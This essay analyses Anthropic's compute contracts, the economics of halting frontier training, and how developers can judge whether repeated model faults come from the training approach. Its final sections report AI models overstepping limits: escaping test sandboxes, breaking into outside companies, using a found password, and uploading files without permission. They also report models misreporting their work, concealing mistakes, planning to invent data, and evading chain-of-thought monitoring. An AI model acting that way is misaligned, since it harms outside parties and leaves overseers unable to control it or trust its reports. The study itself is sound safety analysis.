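This total is higher than the press estimates, but National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that it excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals with no fixed dollar amount. Most of that is probably for the later Google capacity. The prospectus's table of obligations includes about $320 billion of the $895.4 billion, nearly all of it purchase commitments. The rest is presumably mostly leases that have not started and contracts signed after September.

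Anthropic has been moving from renting cloud services to leasing whole data centres and their chips, with partners providing the land, power and daily operation. It began signing these contracts around 30 September. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a 20-year lease on a campus in Kentucky, and some of Anthropic's commitments run until 2045.

None of the totals is an estimate of sunk cost, because they don't subtract what Anthropic could recover, and several include deals it can cancel.

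### What revenue and share prices assume

Anthropic can pay for all this capacity only if it keeps growing fast. Tom's Hardware calculates that its five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once all the capacity is delivered. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute. At that ratio, it would need about $178 billion in annual revenue to cover the five deals. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualized.

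Anthropic expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions*. This is a post on an investors' forum, so it deserves little weight on its own. But the forecast is close to what the contracts require, which suggests that Anthropic signed them with growth of about that size in mind.

Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments in return. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. Anthropic is trying to move them to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, like those it has with its own suppliers. To meet its commitments, the company wrote in its prospectus, "We must grow our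 customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

Investors have also paid for growth in advance. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts the valuation at the listing price at about $1.5 trillion, and *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) puts it at around $2 trillion by the end of the first day's trading. Even the $1.5 trillion is about 22 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, and few investors would pay that for a company they expected to stop growing.

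A high valuation is not money the company has spent. If Anthropic's share price halved, the loss would fall on shareholders, including employees who own shares, and the company would keep all its cash. But it would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money, and might find it harder to keep its staff.

Shareholders can't easily outvote the people running Anthropic. Its seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and Amazon's shares carry no votes. On the day of the listing Dario Amodei, a founder and the chief executive, promised to take as long as necessary over training and releasing models. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said. The founders' voting control makes this promise more believable than it would be from an ordinary chief executive. But that control doesn't reduce the minimum payments to Google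 or Amazon, and Amodei did not offer to give up larger models altogether.

### Suppliers who are also lenders and owners

Several of the companies that Anthropic must pay have also lent it money or bought its shares. Amazon sells it computing capacity, owns part of it and holds $6.2 billion of its convertible notes, which are loans the lender can turn into shares. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in blocks of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity. If Anthropic stopped expanding, it would not receive the rest of that money.

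Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. These sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

Amazon depends on Anthropic in turn. At the end of September, Amazon's cloud customers had committed to buy about $578 billion of services that it had not yet delivered, and Anthropic's minimum commitment is 19 per cent of that. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose a large customer, and its shares in Anthropic and loans to the company would lose value.

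Broadcom has tied itself to Anthropic even more closely by agreeing in March 2026 to lend it up to $42 billion through convertible notes, which Anthropic can use to pay the rent on its chips. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). UA.News reports in *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* that if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the interest rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of their market price. Broadcom would then receive shares worth $100 for every $85 of debt, at the expense of the other shareholders.

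On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion more in the first year. If Anthropic missed its targets because it gave up scaling, the extra cost would be an exit cost, and so a sound reason to hesitate. But $1.7 billion a year is small compared with the minimum payments, which Anthropic owes either way.

Broadcom also guarantees other lenders' loans for buying its chips. Under a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will finance a new company, which will buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. The new company will repay its lenders out of Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic stops paying, the chips will be sold, and Broadcom must make up any difference between the sale price and 72.5 per cent of the amount still outstanding.

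If Anthropic stops paying with $40 billion still outstanding and the chips sell for $15 billion, Broadcom pays $14 billion to bring the lenders' recovery up to the guaranteed $29 billion. The lenders lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion under this deal. An earlier deal of the same kind has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, according to capefearadvisors.

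Guarantees like these make each loan safer for the bank, but Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warned that they may concentrate risk in the wider financial system. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would lose a customer, see the value of its notes fall and have to pay on its guarantees, perhaps just when other AI companies were cancelling orders for the same chips. Broadcom was also among the partners in a planned $26 billion share sale alongside the listing, with Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

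Anthropic's debts to these companies are ordinary obligations, and it gains nothing by shielding suppliers from losses they agreed to risk. The suppliers still have good reason to want Anthropic to continue, and they can influence it through the terms they offer for new loans and capacity. They may accept easier terms if the alternative is a default.

### One training run compared with the whole

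Bengio and colleagues estimate that a single frontier training run costs about $500 million. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments are about 1,800 times as large. That ratio doesn't by itself show that withdrawing a model is trivial beside giving up the strategy, because it compares a few months of computing with contracts that run for up to two decades and could pay for a long series of models. Other comparisons give much smaller ratios.

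| Anthropic's spending or commitments | Amount | Number of $500 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| All purchase commitments and leases, to 2045 | $900.9bn | About 1,800 |
| Cloud minimums and Broadcom leases | $437bn | About 875 |
| Due in the year to 30 September 2027 | $70.7bn | About 140 |
| Compute bill, January 2025 to September 2026 | $26bn | About 50 |
| Training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9bn | About 12 |

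Anthropic also uses the contracted compute to run Claude for paying customers, but this took at most 27 per cent of its compute bill in the first half of 2026. At least two-thirds went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The customer share will probably have to rise for revenue to cover the contracts.

Most of the $900.9 billion is also still unspent. Anthropic could avoid paying for whatever it can cancel, and for blocks of Microsoft's capacity that arrive too late. It could not avoid the $437 billion in minimums and Broadcom leases without its suppliers' agreement, so $437 billion is the better figure for the decision to abandon scaling. That figure still overstates the loss, because Anthropic could use the computers it was paying for. How much of it is sunk depends on what Anthropic could earn from those computers without training larger models.

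## What the commitments would be worth if frontier training stopped

If Anthropic stopped training larger models but kept selling its existing ones, it could recover much of what it owed its suppliers, provided customers or other companies wanted the spare capacity. Otherwise, nearly all of that money would be sunk.

### Moving chips from training to customers

Engineers can move most chips from training to serving customers by loading different software, because both jobs start with the same calculation. To serve a customer, chips run the text of the request through the model's weights and produce an answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and developers usually charge by the token. In training, after the same first step, the chips work backwards through the network to adjust the weights.

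Turning a training cluster over to customers wastes some of the hardware. Training a large model takes many thousands of chips with very fast links between them, but a much smaller group can answer a customer's request, so the developer still pays for links it barely uses.

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware, but does not explain how it divides that resource. It uses chips from Nvidia and AMD as well as Google's and Amazon's own designs. If Anthropic wanted to rent out spare capacity, it would probably find tenants most easily for the Nvidia chips, because many companies already have software for them. But apart from Microsoft's share, the Nvidia capacity is also the easiest for Anthropic to exit. The contracts it can't exit mostly cover Google's and Amazon's chips, which fewer companies know how to use.

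### How Anthropic divided its compute

Tom's Hardware estimated how Anthropic used its compute in the first half of 2026, which cost $8.945 billion according to IBTimes UK.

| Use, first half of 2026 | Cost | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38bn | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64bn | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93bn | 66% |

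Kahn gives a much larger research figure, $9.7 billion, and describes it as the cost of computing and infrastructure for developing future models. It can't all be compute, because adding the $2.4 billion for customers would bring the total to $12.1 billion, well above the $8.945 billion in the prospectus. The $9.7 billion is almost certainly Anthropic's whole research and development expense, including pay. That would fit the company's accounts, where revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion imply total costs of $17.0 billion. Serving customers, research, and sales and marketing (about $3.1 billion on Tom's Hardware's figures) account for $15.2 billion, which leaves a plausible $1.8 billion for administration.

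The $5.93 billion also overstates what a halt to training would free. That figure includes the compute that Anthropic's staff use when they work with Claude, and Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The staff would presumably keep using Claude after a halt, and they would still need compute to test existing models and make them safer.

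### Why a halt could raise profits

Anthropic could save money quickly by giving up the expensive capacity it rents at short notice, which took $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter. If it divided its compute as it had in the first half, about $6.5 billion of that bill went on training, research and internal use. Without the training, it could probably have dropped all the short-term capacity and still served every customer. Saving the $5.0 billion would have turned the quarter's operating loss of $567 million into a profit of about $4.4 billion. The saving would take some time, because even short commitments run for a while.

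Anthropic could also sell more. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that the company wrote in its prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute". In the first half of the year, each dollar spent on serving paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. At that rate, moving a tenth of its $5.93 billion to serving customers would have brought in about $4 billion more revenue in six months. Moving all of it would have brought in about $40 billion more, but nobody has shown that there was enough demand for that.

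22V Research (2026) expects a milder version of this, in which training grows more slowly but doesn't stop. It argues that the share of Anthropic's compute that earns money should rise as demand for frontier training stabilises. It also expects newer chips to produce many more tokens from the same electricity, so margins could grow even while prices fall. A halt would put at risk the customer demand that the forecast assumes.

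Anthropic was not short of cash even while paying for training. thezvi puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion and considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most.

The same reasoning applies to a short pause. Anthropic's contracts and leases require it to pay $69.8 billion in the year to 30 September 2027, or about $8 billion in an average six weeks. It owes that money whether or not it trains, so the $8 billion is not a cost of a six-week pause. The cost is what Anthropic loses by delaying its next model, minus what it earns from the freed capacity in the meantime.

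### How long existing models would keep selling

More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

The 80 per cent reflects how quickly existing customers move to a better model when Anthropic releases one. Their spending then counts as revenue from a new model, but many of them would have stayed with the old one if there had been nothing to move to. The figure therefore does not mean that Anthropic would lose four-fifths of its revenue within six months of its last release. However, customers who switch so readily between Claude models may switch just as readily to a rival's. Muppidi and Hirsch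 report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (2026) that five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing a few of them would cut its revenue substantially.

Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these customers probably include other AI developers that use Claude's answers to train their own models. Those developers would have little reason to keep paying for a model that had stopped improving.

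Free alternatives would catch up quickly. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Yeni Safak. The Chinese company Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13 per cent in April. But Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, which shows that many customers pay more for a better model, at least while it is better.

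Prices are falling too, though estimates of the speed differ greatly. According to the investment research firm Morningstar, the price of processing text with AI has fallen from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. That is a fall of 97 per cent in less than two years, or a halving about every four months. Anthropic's prices have fallen much more slowly. Nolan reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. That is about 5 per cent of second-quarter revenue.

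A developer that halted training could offset some of this by selling more tokens. If Anthropic had served paying customers with all the compute it used in the first half of 2026, except the part that went to free access, it could have done about three and a half times as much paid work. If customers had wanted the extra work, revenue would have stayed at or above its actual level until prices had fallen by about 70 per cent. Prices would fall that far in seven or eight months at Morningstar's rate, or in about six years at 5 per cent a quarter. The slower rate comes from a company that kept releasing better models, so prices would probably fall faster for a model that never improved.

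The developer would also lose one of its ways of cutting costs. Anthropic says typical tasks cost customers about 40 per cent less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, because of a lower price and greater efficiency, and that it preserved its own margins. The developer might get some of these savings without larger models, since it can train small models to imitate large ones. A halt that covered only larger models would therefore do less damage than one that covered all training.

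### Ageing chips

Chips lose value even if they work perfectly, because newer ones produce more tokens for the same money. If the cost of a token on the newest chips halves every two years and prices follow, a chip that earned $100 a day when new will earn $25 a day after four years, though the rent on it may not have changed.

Who bears this loss depends on the contract. Anthropic has agreed to spend minimum amounts with Google and Amazon, and it can probably spend that money on newer machines as the suppliers install them. Its five-year leases with Broadcom cover particular equipment, and it must keep paying for that equipment as it ages. A developer that keeps training can move its older chips to less demanding work and train on the new ones. After a halt, it would have less use for both the old chips and the new ones.

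### An illustration with flat and falling revenue

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that Anthropic stops training, signs no more contracts and finds no other use for the capacity it no longer needs.

If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $69.8 billion of compute due in the first year. It also has to pay its staff, its sales partners and other bills. Its adjusted operating income, which leaves out share-based pay and charitable charges, was $2.5 billion in the third quarter. That implies costs other than compute of about $4.5 billion a quarter, or $18 billion a year. The company would therefore be about $20 billion short in the year to September 2027.

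It has far more than that in reserve, about $252 billion. That total combines its cash and credit at the end of September ($146.6 billion), the proceeds of its listing ($79.4 billion) and its private share sale to suppliers ($26 billion). The last figure comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

Anthropic's payments rise after the first year. The Tribune reports that about $447.5 billion of its commitments is due before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's $69.8 billion leaves $377.7 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or about $116 billion a year. In the table, that sum is spread evenly and other costs stay at $18 billion a year.

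| Revenue after the halt | Year to Sept. 2027 | Year to Sept. 2028 | Year to Sept. 2029 | When the $252bn runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | $68bn | $68bn | $68bn | After 2030 |
| Falls by a quarter each year after the first | $68bn | $51bn | $38bn | Spring 2030 |
| Halves each year after the first | $68bn | $34bn | $17bn | Late 2029 |
| Falls by 80% at once and stays there | $14bn | $14bn | $14bn | Spring 2029 |

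With flat revenue, Anthropic would have about $16 billion left at the end of 2030 and would still owe about $448 billion. Much of that would fall due early, since the Google contract ends in 2033 and Amazon's in 2036. In the other three cases, the company would run out of money between 2029 and 2030. Even in the worst case, it would have more than two years to raise money, renegotiate or start training again. A pause of a few weeks would barely change any of these figures.

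The example leaves out the interest Anthropic earns on its cash and the savings from the staff it would surely cut, both of which would make the money last longer. It also leaves out up to $175 billion of possible payments under deals without fixed amounts, which would make the money run out sooner.

The result depends most on the assumption that spare capacity earns nothing. To serve $68 billion of revenue at the first half's ratio, Anthropic would need only about $10 billion of compute a year. From late 2027 it would therefore be paying about $106 billion a year for idle capacity and running a shortfall of about $66 billion a year. Renting out that capacity for about 62 cents on the dollar would eliminate the shortfall, though 38 cents of each dollar would be sunk. If it rented for only 20 cents, 80 cents would be sunk and Anthropic would still lose money.

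### Why the next training run looks nearly free

Under a take-or-pay commitment, Anthropic has to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it. If the next training run uses $500 million of compute at contract prices, the run therefore costs Anthropic only what that capacity would otherwise have earned or saved.

| What the capacity would do otherwise | What the run really costs |
|---|---|
| Stand idle | Almost nothing |
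| Go to a tenant at 60 cents on the dollar | $300m |
| Replace capacity rented at short notice | More than $500m |
| Serve waiting customers at the first half's average revenue | Up to about $2.8bn |

The last figure is the $3.4 billion of revenue that the capacity would bring in, minus partner fees and marketing. In late 2026, a training run was costly for Anthropic, even though it had already agreed to pay for many of the chips, because customers were waiting and short-term capacity was expensive. If demand weakened, the run would become nearly free just when Anthropic most wanted a better model to win customers back.

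Suppose demand has weakened, the chips stand idle and the new model would add $200 million to profits before the cost of compute. If the compute for the training run cost its full price of $500 million, the run would lose $300 million, and a developer that paid for compute as it went would not start it. Anthropic would gain $200 million by going ahead. This is not a sunk cost error, because a new owner who took over the company with the same contracts would do the same. A manager would make that error by insisting on the run because the chips were already paid for, even though a tenant would pay $300 million to use them. The company would then be $100 million worse off than if it had rented them out.

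The low cost applies only to compute. If the new model might cause serious harm, the developer still has to count the expected cost of legal claims and lost customers. A 1 per cent chance of a $20 billion loss cancels the whole gain from a run that would bring in $200 million. Idle capacity also makes other work cheap, including safety tests on existing models, so a developer can keep its chips busy without training a larger model.

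Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, and Tom's Hardware counts about $245 billion of new minimums and leases after that. Anthropic could have refused each contract, but once it signed, the next several runs became cheaper. A company that considers only one run at a time may therefore find good reasons to continue every time, even if it would have been better off not signing. A company that doubts its scaling strategy could sensibly use the capacity it already has and sign for no more.

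### When debt makes growth necessary

The contracts also raise the amount that Anthropic has to earn. If its revenue stayed flat, Anthropic could not cut its costs to match, and it would be about $236 billion short by the end of 2030 unless it found another use for its capacity. If executives believe that only better models can bring in that much money, they will see further training as necessary as well as cheap.

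Heavy debt can also give shareholders a reason to gamble. Suppose a company owes $100 billion and would have $60 billion to repay it if it stopped training. Its shareholders would get nothing. A risky training run has a one-in-five chance of leaving the company with $200 billion and otherwise leaves it with $20 billion. On average, the run lowers the company's value from $60 billion to $56 billion. But it gives the shareholders a one-in-five chance of $100 billion, while the amount lenders and suppliers can expect falls from $60 billion to $36 billion. The shareholders are risking money owed to others, so they are not making a mistake about sunk costs. With $252 billion available, Anthropic was a long way from this position in November 2026, but it could come closer if revenue stalled while its bills grew.

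### Halting alone and halting together

Whether a halt would raise profits or break the business depends largely on how long it lasts and whether rivals halt too.

If Anthropic alone stopped, it could probably find users for its chips, because other developers would still be competing for capacity. Selling its models would be harder, because rivals would overtake them within months. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down on its own beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and wants any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry.

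If all the leading developers stopped together, their models would stay competitive for longer, although developers of open models could still catch up unless they stopped too. But every developer would have spare training capacity, so rents and token prices would fall. Data centre owners would lose customers for new data centres. According to Yeni Safak, the International Monetary Fund fears that if AI proves less profitable than expected, it could cause what the fund calls a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives. A long halt across the industry could cause all three.

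Other developers may also be less able to afford a halt than Anthropic. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to capefearadvisors' summary of accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. OpenAI's revenue has grown a lot since then, but a company whose costs are so far above its revenue has less time to find other uses for its chips.

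## Telling a fault in one model from a fault in the training approach

A developer has to weigh its contracts and data centres only when it has reason to stop more than one model. It therefore needs to know whether a fault will recur in the next model.

### Why a rollback can fail

A fault is local if it comes from something particular to one training run, such as a badly designed reward, and general if the training approach tends to produce it in any model. Rolling back a model fixes only local faults.

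The hypothetical developer's testers traced a model's false reports to week six of RL, and returning to the week-five checkpoint cost $210 million more than finishing the run. The extra money was well spent if a new set of tasks in week six taught the model to misreport. But if every week's tasks rewarded finished work, and the graders could not check whether the model's account of its work was true, the model would get more reward by claiming success. The tendency to misreport would grow slowly until the testers could see it in week six. The week-five checkpoint would already have a weaker form of the fault, and five more weeks of the same training would bring it back.

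Sometimes several models share a fault because they share one part of their training. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a second-hand account in a forum post, describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in May 2026. OpenAI had accidentally let some RL rewards depend on the model's chain of thought, the notes it writes before answering. Developers avoid this because a model could learn to write notes that please the grader and hide what it is really doing. The error affected several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw no clear sign that the notes had become less informative, corrected the rewards and went on using RL. So a mistake can persist through several releases without discrediting the whole approach.

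A local fault can also spread to later models, through training data that the faulty model wrote or answers that it graded, and withdrawing the original model does not remove the fault from them. Anthropic warned investors that models that help build their successors could copy flaws into them, and that these flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

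In other cases it is hard to say which checkpoints are clean. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI found agents in training had used an internal software store to pass notes between runs that were supposed to be separate. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models trained for months with access to a shared message board before the company noticed. A rollback would have to go back to before the models had that access, and the developer would lose months of work.

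### What to blame when a prediction fails

Scientists face the same problem when an observation contradicts a theory, because a theory makes predictions only in combination with other assumptions. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists protect a "hard core" of central claims by revising the "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around it when a prediction fails. For example, they may revise the assumption that an instrument is reliable or that there is no unseen body.

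Two episodes in astronomy show that this can go well or badly. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed slightly, and they again proposed an unknown planet, which they named Vulcan, but nobody confirmed a sighting. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity, so this time the fault had been in the core theory.

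Lakatos did not object to protecting the core. He called a programme "progressive" if the repairs led to new predictions that came true, as the one about Neptune did, and "degenerating" if each repair only explained away the latest failure.

For a leading AI developer, the core might be the claim that RL on long tasks, with ever more compute, yields models that people can control. The belt includes the rewards, the monitoring and the sandboxes, which are sealed environments where agents can act without touching real systems. The developer can blame any particular failure on the belt, and will often be right.

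*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a repair of this kind. A model built for long tasks had failed in ways that existing tests missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the pause but argued that this method works only if the developer uses each failure to find the underlying problem, and that a developer that patches one symptom after another is "sitting on a time bomb". By Lakatos's criterion, OpenAI's repairs would count as progressive if the new tests caught later models' faults before anyone relied on those models, and as degenerating if each new model failed in a way that called for more new tests.

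Lakatos gave no point at which scientists must abandon a degenerating programme. Some programmes recover, and he thought scientists could reasonably stay with an old one until they had a better one. This advice will appeal to a developer that knows no other way to train equally capable agents. But a developer that keeps a faulty approach while it looks for a better one can harm other people, whereas astronomers who searched for Vulcan mostly wasted their own time.

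### How quickly recurrences should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much repeated failures should count. It starts with the odds that the fault is in the training approach rather than in one model. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the fault is in the approach divided by its probability if the fault is in the one model.

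Suppose a developer finds a fault, traces it to a plausible local cause and repairs it. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the fault is general, or odds of 1 to 9. It puts the chance of the fault reappearing in the next model at 80 per cent if the fault is general and 20 per cent if it is local. Because a recurrence is four times as likely if the fault is general, each one multiplies the odds by four. The first recurrence raises them to 4 to 9, or a 31 per cent chance, the second to 16 to 9, or 64 per cent, and the third to 64 to 9, or 88 per cent.

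Suppose a colleague explains away each recurrence separately, blaming, for example, a careless contractor or an unusual task. He thinks accidents are so common that even a local fault would seem to recur 53 per cent of the time. His likelihood ratio is 80 to 53, or about 1.5.

| Recurrences in later models | Chance that the fault is general, ratio of 4 | Chance that the fault is general, ratio of 1.5 |
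|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 14% |
| 2 | 64% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 97% | 36% |
| 5 | 99% | 46% |
| 6 | Over 99% | 56% |

The colleague needs six recurrences to pass 50 per cent, and this delay can be expensive. If giving up the approach would cost $20 billion in forgone profit and exit costs, and keeping it would cost $50 billion should the fault be general, the developer should give it up once the probability of a general fault exceeds 40 per cent. The first assessor reaches that point after two recurrences and the colleague after five, so the developer would build three more faulty models on the colleague's advice.

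Two people can correctly calculate the chance that the training approach is at fault and still get different answers, because they disagree about how often a sound approach would fail by accident. People whose jobs depend on the approach have a motive to set that figure high. Students in Arkes and Blumer's study gave a project a better chance of success when money had already been spent on it, and a developer's staff may do the same. A developer can guard against this by writing down, before it tests the next model, how likely a failure would be if the approach were sound and how likely it would be if the approach were flawed.

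A clean result is evidence too. If the next model is free of the fault, the first assessor's odds that the training approach is to blame fall by a factor of four, so a clean model after one recurrence takes him from 31 per cent back to 10. This assumes that the tests would find any fault. If a model with the fault hides it from testers half the time, a clean result takes him only from 31 to 23 per cent. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Clean results from such a model are therefore weaker evidence than clean results from earlier models.

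The rule also assumes that each recurrence brings new information. If one broken test trips two models, the second failure adds almost nothing.

A developer can test for this without waiting for accidents by training two small models from the same base, one without the suspected reward, and checking whether both develop the fault. If both do, that reward is not the cause. OpenAI took a step in this direction in August 2026, when it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was holding back its largest planned RL run while it studied model behaviour in smaller runs. Small runs cost far less than a failed large one, but they don't reveal faults that appear only in more capable models.

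### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that agents it was testing had left a locked environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their own models had escaped from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The three rivals train their models in broadly similar ways, and their reports came within weeks of one another. If each failure were an independent recurrence, an assessor using a ratio of 4 would put the chance of a general fault at 64 per cent.

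The companies' explanations mostly concerned the tests and the security around them. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic's prospectus attributes its cases to an error in cybersecurity tests run with an outside partner. The error left the test environment connected to the internet despite instructions to disable access. Four models reached real systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no evidence that they had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another.

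These four cases count as fewer than four pieces of evidence, because a single mistake in setting up the tests may have exposed all four models. If it did, the cases are close to one observation, and an assessor would be wrong to count them as one failure and three recurrences and go from 10 per cent to 88. The same caution applies to cases from different companies that hire the same testing firm or copy each other's test designs.

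Cybersecurity tests also differ from ordinary use. The tester asks the model to attack something, and the model may treat every system it can reach as a permitted target. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to find out the most it could do. An agent's conduct in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how the version that customers get will behave.

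An early version of one of Anthropic's models was given an impossible task, and it persisted to the point of using a password it had found to take control of an outside organisation's system. The testers had connected it to the internet by mistake, which explains how it reached that system, but the persistence came from the model. RL rewards a model for finishing tasks, so the training approach could plausibly have produced this persistence.

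Over time, OpenAI attributed its safety incidents to broader causes. It first responded with proposals for stricter RL training, and by November it had concluded from the Hugging Face case that sandboxes alone cannot restrain highly capable models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* and a later report from the same Chinese technology site. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* reports that the company had also told the news site Axios that six further incidents, disclosed in September, resulted from insufficient security controls and from models advancing faster than it had expected. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to justify scaling at maximum speed, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls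 Out Formal Reporting Framework*. He was describing a problem across the industry, though he did not conclude that any developer should give up RL.

Better evidence comes from cases where nobody had asked the model to attack anything. Some of OpenAI's six incidents arose in routine work. In two of them, models uploaded files to public websites without permission to get around the limits of their tools. OpenAI found a local cause for one of these too, a badly configured file system that had helped push a group of agents into sharing a spreadsheet through a public site.

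The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity testing. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the count comes from an outside tester, it doesn't rely on companies reporting on themselves. The difference also suggests that models from the same broad approach can vary a great deal, unless the institute simply tested Mythos 5 more.

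### A fault that came back in weaker form

OpenAI's models are a better test than the break-ins of whether a fault recurs, because the company looked for the same fault in successive models. During a long task, a model writes summaries of its progress so that it can continue when its working memory is full. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found summaries that instructed the model to conceal mistakes or other misconduct when it continued. One proposed inventing missing historical data and admitting this only if the user asked. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected such behaviour in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it monitored in Sol's training, and in 0.27 per cent of those from GPT-6 Astra's.

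The fault came back in the next model, but about one-eighth as often. Someone who only counted recurrences would treat this as evidence of a general fault and miss the improvement. The lower rate could mean that OpenAI's changes were working, or that the model had become better at hiding its intentions.

The later GPT-6 models did not continue the improvement. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was less truthful than its predecessor about what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

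An assessor who started at 10 per cent after Sol, and counted GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2 as three recurrences, would reach 88 per cent with a ratio of 4 for each, or 27 per cent with a ratio of 1.5. The 88 per cent is too high. The three models belong to one family, and thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI hoped to train later GPT-6 models from the same base as 6.1. A fault in that base could explain more than one of the recurrences. Leaving out an obstacle is also a milder fault than planning to invent data. Counting only two recurrences gives a range of 20 to 64 per cent, which is still well above the starting 10 per cent and enough to justify small paired runs that would test the approach directly.

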